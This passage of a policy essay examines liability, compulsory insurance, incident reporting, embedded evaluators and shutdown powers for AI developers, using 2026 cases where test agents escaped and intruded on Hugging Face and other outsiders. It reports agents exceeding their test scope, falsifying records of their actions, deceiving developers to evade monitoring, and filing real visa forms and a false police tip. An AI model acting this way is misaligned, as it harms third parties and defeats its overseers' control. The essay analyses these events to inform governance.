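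A good reason to prefer existing law is that judges can apply general principles to machines that no legislator foresaw, whereas a detailed statute on AI agents could be out of date within a year. Dean Ball, a policy writer, drafted a bill on this basis that would "clarify and reinforce the common law", the law that judges develop case by case (Ball, in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*).

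Judges need cases, but Eastland found few precedents on who is liable for autonomous agents or how careful their developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. According to Stanciuc, the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

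Courts will set precedents, but slowly. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and nine months later an appeals court had ruled only on a temporary ban. In 2023, the Institute for Law & AI argued to senators that courts can be slow because they decide only the facts in front of them, and gave this as a reason for Congress to act.

According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Read literally, that describes the CLAIM Act better than existing law, under which a creator usually pays only if somebody proves fault. The Fulcrum summarises a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Bessent's position conflicts with that framework when a customer's agent does the damage, but not when an accident happens during a developer's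 own test, because then no third party is misusing anything.

The administration has also sought voluntary safety commitments, which AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump called them "morally binding", but a moral commitment would not give Hugging Face grounds to sue anyone who broke it.

### The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, victims must prove what happened inside the developer. Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an impossible burden, because the design and safety decisions are "locked inside" a few companies. This is somewhat overstated, since a court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident and can order a company to hand over documents. But both take time and money. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has already published an account of how they broke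 in.

Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never hear about. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a $50,000 change to the test that would cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1%, saving outsiders $100,000 on average. If no other company makes this change, a court is unlikely to find the developer careless for omitting it, so negligence gives the developer little reason to make it. A strictly liable developer would save money by making it. This is a considerable advantage in AI, where the best precautions may not have been invented yet.

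Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, supports strict liability in fewer cases. According to LaCasse, he would apply it to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. For other losses, he suggested letting victims sue under an amended CFAA if an agent commits a cyberattack. Under this plan, a patient injured when an agent shut down a hospital's computers would not have to prove fault, but Hugging Face might. The distinction makes some sense because the number of people physically injured is limited, while one outage can cause financial losses at thousands of businesses.

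Some AI disasters could be so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should charge for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller, related accident happens. They would do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. US courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement for uninsurable risks.

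To see how this would work, suppose that each round of tests has a 2% chance of a $10 million intrusion and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

Expected loss from the catastrophe: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million per round

Punitive damages for each intrusion: $1 million ÷ 2% = $50 million

The developer would pay $10 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages after each intrusion. Over many rounds of testing, it would pay on average for both the risk of intrusion and the risk of catastrophe. Weil would apply most of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. The intrusion into Hugging Face seems a good candidate, because monitoring that stopped agents from working together against outsiders might also prevent a much worse attack.

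The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure the one-in-a-million figure. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the punitive damages should be $500 million instead of $50 million, and a jury would have to choose between these amounts on very little evidence. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $500 million award would be fifty times the compensation, compared with five times for the $50 million award.

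### Objections

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it does but isn't paid for all the good. Suppose the $500,000 round of tests also exposes software flaws, and fixing them is worth $300,000 to other companies. Society would gain $200,000 overall, but the developer would still expect to lose $100,000 and would cancel the tests. A government could fix this by paying for useful discoveries, much as bug bounties do, but none of the five bills is mainly designed to do that.

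Reason (2025) argued that two of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. It noted that the AI LEAD Act defines harm broadly, including emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". This concern about the bill is fair because companies cannot easily predict what such claims would cost. It applies less strongly to liability for damaged computer networks, where the victim can show repair bills.

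Stricter liability might be hardest on small developers. A large company can absorb an occasional $10 million claim, but a start-up with the same safety record could go bankrupt after its first. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids much of this problem by covering only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that costs tens of millions of dollars or more to reach. It also exempts universities and start-ups that build products on another developer's model.

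Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. The model bill would make a large developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by such a model, or by any model derived from it, for five years after release. Some developers would probably stop releasing their best models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models because the models help defenders. Hugging Face had to use one to investigate the attack when commercial models refused. But attackers can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a complete exemption would leave outsiders to pay for a risk that the developer chose to create.

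Strict liability helps least when nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay only 24% of the loss, mainly because many victims could not identify the developer or did not claim. Every claim that was made already succeeded, so strict liability cannot raise this figure, and the developer still would not buy the monitoring. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has noted that people harmed by AI may not realise that AI was involved.

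Higher damages could make up for some missing claims. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that a company which often escapes liability should pay proportionately more when it is held liable. In this example, slightly more than doubling each award would lead the developer to buy the monitoring, and multiplying awards by about 4.2 would make it bear the whole expected loss. But the few victims who claimed would then receive far more than they lost, while the others would still get nothing.

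### Splitting the bill

Several parties may contribute to one accident: the developer that trains the model and decides which safeguards it has, the deployer that chooses what the agent may access, the contractor that builds the test environment, and the user who gives the instructions. Each should arguably pay for the harm it could have prevented more cheaply than the others, but if a victim must sue all four, the legal fees could exceed the cost of repairs.

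Lawmakers can help victims by making the companies jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. That company then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose a contractor leaves a test environment online, the developer fails to check it, and an AI agent does $1 million of damage. A court assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to the contractor, which can pay only $100,000. The victim could still collect the full $1 million from the developer.

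If each pays only its own share: $600,000 + $100,000 = $700,000

If they are jointly and severally liable: $900,000 + $100,000 = $1,000,000

The second rule makes the developer pay $300,000 for its contractor's carelessness. That may seem unfair, but it gives the developer a reason to hire an insured contractor and check its work, as the four developers that used Irregular could have done.

The bills divide liability between developers and deployers differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers could be liable for modifying or misusing a system without authorisation, but they could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)). Blackburn's draft would treat a deployer as the developer if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the product.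 The Future of Life Institute's model bill puts strict liability only on large developers and would probably exempt a contractor that merely supplied a testing tool. Deployers and contractors would still face ordinary negligence claims.

Contracts could undo any of these arrangements. A developer can require its customers to cover its legal costs, even though they cannot inspect or retrain the AI system. The model bill would void such requirements. The change would mostly help small deployers, because large ones can bargain for better terms.

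In the museum's case, it would be wrong to hold only the developer liable. The travel company chose the task and could have limited the agent to one request a second, while the developer may not have known that the museum existed. By contrast, Andrew, who wanted a place in a gym class, had no practical way of knowing that his agent would cancel another person's reservation to test a flaw, so the developer or the maker of the agent software should bear more of the responsibility. The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably not hold him liable, since he did not know what the agent would do.

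### When a company cannot pay

Liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the developer in the monitoring example is a start-up with $2 million. Its agents can still do $10 million of damage, and a court will certainly make the start-up pay as much of that as it can.

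Saving to society from monitoring: 8% × $10 million = $800,000

Saving to the start-up: 8% × $2 million = $160,000

The start-up would not spend $400,000 on monitoring to save $160,000. Monitoring would pay for itself only if the start-up had at least $5 million in assets. Using punitive damages to raise the award from $10 million to $60 million would not help, because the company could not pay even the $10 million.

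Large developers can afford the accidents seen so far, and Hugging Face's bill would be small for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. But they are judgment-proof against a catastrophe, meaning that they could not pay for all the damage. If a developer could raise $20 billion and its model did $500 billion of damage, 96% of the loss would fall on other people. A high share price may not help the developer pay, because investors would probably sell the shares as soon as they heard about the accident.

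A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. To prevent this, the model bill would extend liability to companies that control a developer's day-to-day decisions. The same problem could affect the corporations proposed in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which would be run by AI agents, owned by identifiable people, and able to hold property and be sued. The agents would have a reason to obey the law, because paying damages would use up resources they needed for their goals. But a corporation with $10,000 would risk only $10,000, so the law would have to require minimum capital or insurance.

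### How compulsory insurance would help

Many countries require drivers to have insurance because most drivers could not pay for a serious crash. If the start-up had to insure itself for $10 million, a fair premium (ignoring the insurer's costs and profit) would be:

Without monitoring: 10% × $10 million = $1,000,000

With monitoring: 2% × $10 million = $200,000

Monitoring would now save the start-up $800,000 in premiums and cost $400,000, so the start-up would buy it. If it could afford neither the monitoring nor the higher premium, it would have to give up the tests. If it ran them anyway, outsiders would be subsidising it by taking on a risk it could not cover.

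This works only if the insurer can see whether the monitoring is running. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the start-up saves nothing by being careful. It would have less reason to buy the monitoring than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for damage that might otherwise have cost the start-up its $2 million. Poorly designed compulsory insurance can therefore make accidents more likely, although the victims would at least be paid.

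Weil would require insurance so that companies could afford the punitive damages he proposes. Several states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so lawmakers would first have to change that rule. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require insurance, even though it deals with losses large enough to bankrupt a developer.

Insurance could also increase the number of claims. When an insurer pays a victim's losses, it usually gains the right to sue whoever caused them. Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons not to sue OpenAI, but an insurer that had paid for Hugging Face's repairs would care much less about the relationship between the two companies. Strict liability would make such suits cheaper because the insurer would not have to prove fault.

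### What insurers cover

Insurers have been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, businesses' ordinary cover against claims for injury or damage.

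These exclusions may matter less for network intrusions than they first appear to, because standard general liability policies already cover damage only to tangible property, which they define to exclude electronic data. A developer would probably need a cyber or professional liability policy to cover a claim like Hugging Face's, and coverage would depend on the wording. A policy that covers attacks on the developer's own network may not cover an attack by the developer's agents on someone else's.

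Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Car insurance works because crashes are mostly independent of each other, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could affect agents at thousands of businesses at the same time. In a small example of this, a single test run put Claude's harmful package on 15 systems within about an hour.

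Insurance cover for the largest AI developers was limited. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Such a reserve could pay victims, but no insurer would check the company's precautions.

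Some specialist insurers check AI systems before arranging cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, tests them against its own safety standard. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model and can pay out if it later performs much worse. These policies mainly protect businesses whose chatbots or agents make mistakes. There is little public evidence that any insurer adjusts its premiums based on how well a developer isolates its test computers.

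Cyber insurance suggests that such pricing is possible but takes time. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, found that some US insurers charged a flat rate, while others started from revenue or assets and adjusted the price for the client's industry and security. Insurers have many years of claims for stolen records and ransom payments, but for intrusions by escaped agents they have only a few cases from 2026, and the victims have not published their costs.

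### Shared funds and the nuclear model

The US nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides money in two layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments.

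With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Operators pay into it only after an accident, and no accident has been large enough to need it. The first layer covered the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, as Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). AI developers might do the same if each had to pay for the others' accidents. The four that shared a testing contractor, for example, might have told one another what they knew about it before all of them had an incident. But there are far fewer large AI developers than reactors, so five companies would have to promise $3 billion each to raise $15 billion.

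The Act also caps the industry's liability at about $15.5 billion. Above that, Congress decides how to compensate victims, and taxpayers may have to contribute. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, about $70 billion at the time and more than four times the American cap. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, but it effectively makes every company judgment-proof for losses above it. A cap for AI developers would be hard to justify unless the government also supervised them about as closely as it supervises nuclear plants.

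Price-Anderson would do little for the museum either, because web requests are much harder to trace to an agent's developer than radiation is to a reactor. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a better model for harm that is hard to trace. It has drawn much of its money from a tax on oil, and it can pay to clean up a spill even if nobody knows which ship caused it. When investigators identify the ship, the fund can recover the cleanup costs from its owner.

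An equivalent fund for AI could charge developers for the computing they use. At one cent per GPU hour, the 3 million hours that OpenAI spent investigating the Hugging Face intrusion would have raised $30,000, enough to repay 48 museums that each lost $620. Because every developer would pay the same rate, a flat charge would not reward developers for running their agents more carefully. The fund would also have to check claims cheaply, because an hour of a lawyer's time on each one could cost more than the museum's hosting bill.

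## Incident reporting, outside inspection and powers to stop a system

A compensation fund can repay only people who know they have lost something. The first two companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed when Anthropic contacted them, so they wouldn't have applied. Money also can't repair every loss. Hugging Face could replace a stolen password, but nobody can make a copied file private again, and if an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, no payment could undo the death.

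Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would often escape a claim, while lawsuits work better when the company understands the risk much better than the government, since officials might then choose the wrong rules. An AI developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of a small intrusion may never claim, which favors rules. But the developer knows far more than any official about what its agents have done, so governments need information from developers before they can write sensible rules or decide when to step in.

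### Who has to report what

No federal law in the United States generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour it finds in testing. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes some narrower duties. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain personal data.

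Neither duty is much help to the owner of a small wiki that an agent has damaged. The damage is too small to interest the developer's investors and may involve no personal data. The breach laws could even require Hugging Face to warn its users while OpenAI had no duty to warn Hugging Face.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for developers of the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. The table uses the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and, for New York's RAISE Act, the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

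| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | A catastrophe; death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; some deception of the developer | Nearly the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights |
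| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Who hears about it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
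| Notice to the victim | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If somebody could soon die or suffer serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that some other rules use tiered reporting deadlines. The EU's voluntary code of practice, for example, allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

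### Why these laws missed the 2026 intrusions

New York's law was not yet in force in July, and California's SB 53 probably did not apply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole no model weights and injured nobody, and the damage is unlikely to have reached $1 billion, which is about ten times the company's annual revenue. The only other possible ground for a report is deception. SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, except during an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

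METR found that some agents had falsified their own actions. OpenAI's test measured hacking and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. But the deception must also show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and OpenAI could argue that small falsifications do not show that. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the three state laws' reporting duties. The deception clause fits the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases even less well, because those models mostly did what a test told them to do, but to the wrong target.

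The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's intrusions triggered SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed its own without having to. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, earlier wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake and believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

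The EU AI Act may have come closer, because its list of incidents includes serious harm to property. But the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release, which would help OpenAI with its unreleased research model. In its first statement, as quoted by KQED, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If that model was already on the European market, the exemption would be harder to use.

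Even if a law had applied, Hugging Face might not have heard anything. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention victims, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. This omission is serious because a developer has less reason to be careful when its victims cannot identify it.

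Most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone had read the records, so a better law might also require developers to check the records of risky tests within a week. If they then had 72 hours to tell the victim, the company whose systems Claude entered in April would have heard within 10 days instead of after at least 88.

### The White House's demand

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, about further incidents. One of its models had been practising on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In July, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October,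 and the police complained about the delay, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

The task force replied the same day that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, in which the task force calls the process "not optional". The task force also told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public" and to help those affected.

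The statement goes further than any of the three laws, since it covers tests, sets no minimum amount of damage and includes the victims. But a developer cannot tell what would happen if it disobeyed. As Curi and colleagues point out, the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, and legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the government to rely on.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

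The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that may prove more useful than the demand. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly includes events that could have caused harm but did not, and suggests that insurers could use the reports to estimate risks.

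The agencies' definition fits the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which set off an alert on 27 June. If the company had been required to report control incidents within 72 hours, officials would have known by 30 June, 11 days before the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report might have arrived on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Officials might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's staff did, but they could have asked why the tests were continuing.

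### When reporting backfires

A candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer warns that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers may therefore want the report to be as vague as the law allows.

Aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots and others can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. According to *AI incident reporting*, a review of rules in several industries, the system has succeeded because it is confidential, voluntary and non-punitive. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

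According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. This is a reasonable trade if it covers only government penalties. If it also blocked claims by victims, they would in effect give up compensation so that the government could get information.

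Publishing a report too early could show attackers a flaw that nobody has fixed, or embarrass a victim that would rather stay anonymous. The developer can manage both problems by telling the victim and the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI told JFrog of the flaw in its software about two weeks before describing the attack publicly, and still calls one affected company only "Organization 1".

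Officials may also receive a report and not act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review each report from a developer, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the office's first summary to the legislature, which will contain only anonymous, combined information. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business over 16 years but did not uncover his fraud.

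Publication lets outsiders notice what officials miss. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's promises with what it had released. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on losing control of a model. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, the maximum fine for a violation equals about 18 hours' revenue, so the prospect of bad publicity may matter more.

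### Inspectors inside the companies

An incident report contains only what the developer has noticed and recognised as a problem, while an outside inspector can also look for problems the developer missed. Anthropic discovered its fourth intrusion while gathering records to share with METR.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

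OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

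Both arrangements improve on METR's summer investigation, which lasted six days and did not cover the warnings in May. Inspectors who stay can ask about an alert on the day it arrives. The agreed scope could still seriously limit what they find at OpenAI, because an assessor who studies how models reason might never learn that a test network has an open internet connection.

Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, METR can only publish its findings or leave. Even government examiners can become too close to the people they inspect. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision and found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks.

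There is good evidence on how to reduce this dependence. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers still choose their own inspectors. A public body could choose them instead, and a levy on developers could fund the inspections.

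Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, asked senators in September to require embedded evaluators. He may be right, though Apollo would probably get work from such a law. LaCasse reports that at the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to give outsiders their incident logs and disclose how much computing power they use to control their models.

Inspection can also put third parties at risk. Irregular and the British government's institute were both testing models for safety when agents reached external systems. Reading a developer's records doesn't create this risk, but inspectors who run new attacks should have to isolate those attacks as carefully as the developer does.

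### Testing for the government

AI executives signed an industry accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House on 29 September. It includes a voluntary testing programme. Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to a report that Stan links to. The accord is only a moral commitment, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead people about their safety. A developer that advertised its commitment and then ignored it might therefore face a deception case.

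The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, even if the government had not proved that the model was dangerous.

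This would be a strong check on release but a weaker one on accidents before release, because the ban applies when a model leaves the developer's custody. A government tester would also need the skills to find what the company had missed. A proposal that Merken and Scarcella describe could apply earlier, because it would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. That evidence could include proof that a test network had no connection to the internet.

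### Who could order a shutdown

The companies themselves ordered every pause in 2026. Several proposals would let someone else order one, but they require very different amounts of proof.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | That a serious incident has already happened, outside structured testing |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | That a catastrophic risk is imminent |
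| Stop Rogue AI Act | The owner of the network | Nothing, since it concerns the owner's own network |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) records. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report incidents within 15 days. The Secretary could order a shutdown, or something milder, after any of these:

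- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The Secretary could issue the order without a court's permission. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to appeal to a federal court. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order, and ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

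The attack on Hugging Face might satisfy the last two conditions, but the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they were on somebody else's servers, and OpenAI could answer that they were still working on a task it had set. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover this kind of incident. Congress could correct this by excluding only tests that stay within the developer's own systems.

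TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the objection that businesses that rely on a model might suffer if the government suddenly turned it off. A hospital could lose a tool mid-shift. The bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. The objection barely applies to stopping an internal test, because no customer depends on one.

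Anthropic's draft bill would set a higher bar for blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress.

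Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, a real danger when a shutdown could cost billions. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours, and an intrusion of that size would not count as a catastrophe. One compromise would let officials order a short pause on weaker evidence and require a court to approve anything longer.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If its threshold for "catastrophic" is similar to those in California and New York, the framework would not cover intrusions like those of 2026 either.

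The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal agency write standards to help organisations find the agents on their networks, monitor them and cut off their access (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). It gives the government no power to shut anything down. A hospital could cut off an agent it suspected within minutes, but it would also pay for the monitoring, so the bill leaves much of the cost of other companies' agents with third parties.

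None of these powers would have stopped the July attack while it was happening, because nobody who held them would have known about it. The best time to intervene was between 27 June and 7 July, after the first alert and before OpenAI resumed testing. To intervene then, officials would have needed both an early report of a control incident and the power to act before any outsider was harmed, and no proposal in the table provides both.

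### Large firms and gaps in the rules

Reports, inspectors and shutdown systems cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Its own intrusion may have changed its position. The company also has monitors and outside assessors already, so a law requiring them would cost its competitors more.

Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical incidents, but its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same revenue threshold and covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

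Federal law could also weaken the states' rules. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One national rule would be simpler, especially for small developers. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither the federal duties nor the state rules in force.

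Thresholds based on a developer's size also exclude some companies that create the risk. Irregular built the test environments involved in intrusions by four developers' models, but SB 53 would not require reports from a testing contractor that trains no large model, or from the travel company that overloaded the museum's website. For testing at least, a better rule might apply to anyone who runs a capable model with its safeguards off, whatever their revenue, and require them to check the internet connection first and report any escape.

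## Identifying AI agents and charging them for access

The museum controls its own server, so it can try to find out who sent an agent, turn the agent away or ask for payment without waiting for a new law or a developer's report. All of these methods need some cooperation from the agent or its operator, and the cheapest method depends on it completely.

### Asking crawlers to keep away

Since 1994, website owners have published instructions for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt. The IETF made the format a formal standard in 2022. Suppose the museum uses the file to ask crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, a request that many sites make although it is not part of the standard. A polite agent downloads robots.txt before anything else, reads the instruction and slows down. In an eight-hour night it could make:

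8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30 seconds = 960 requests

If the travel company's agent made 60,000 requests on the night the site failed, the delay would have prevented more than 98% of them. But the server does not enforce robots.txt, so an agent that never opens the file can request pages at any speed. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that a site owner also cannot use the file to set a price or to check that a crawler calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI.

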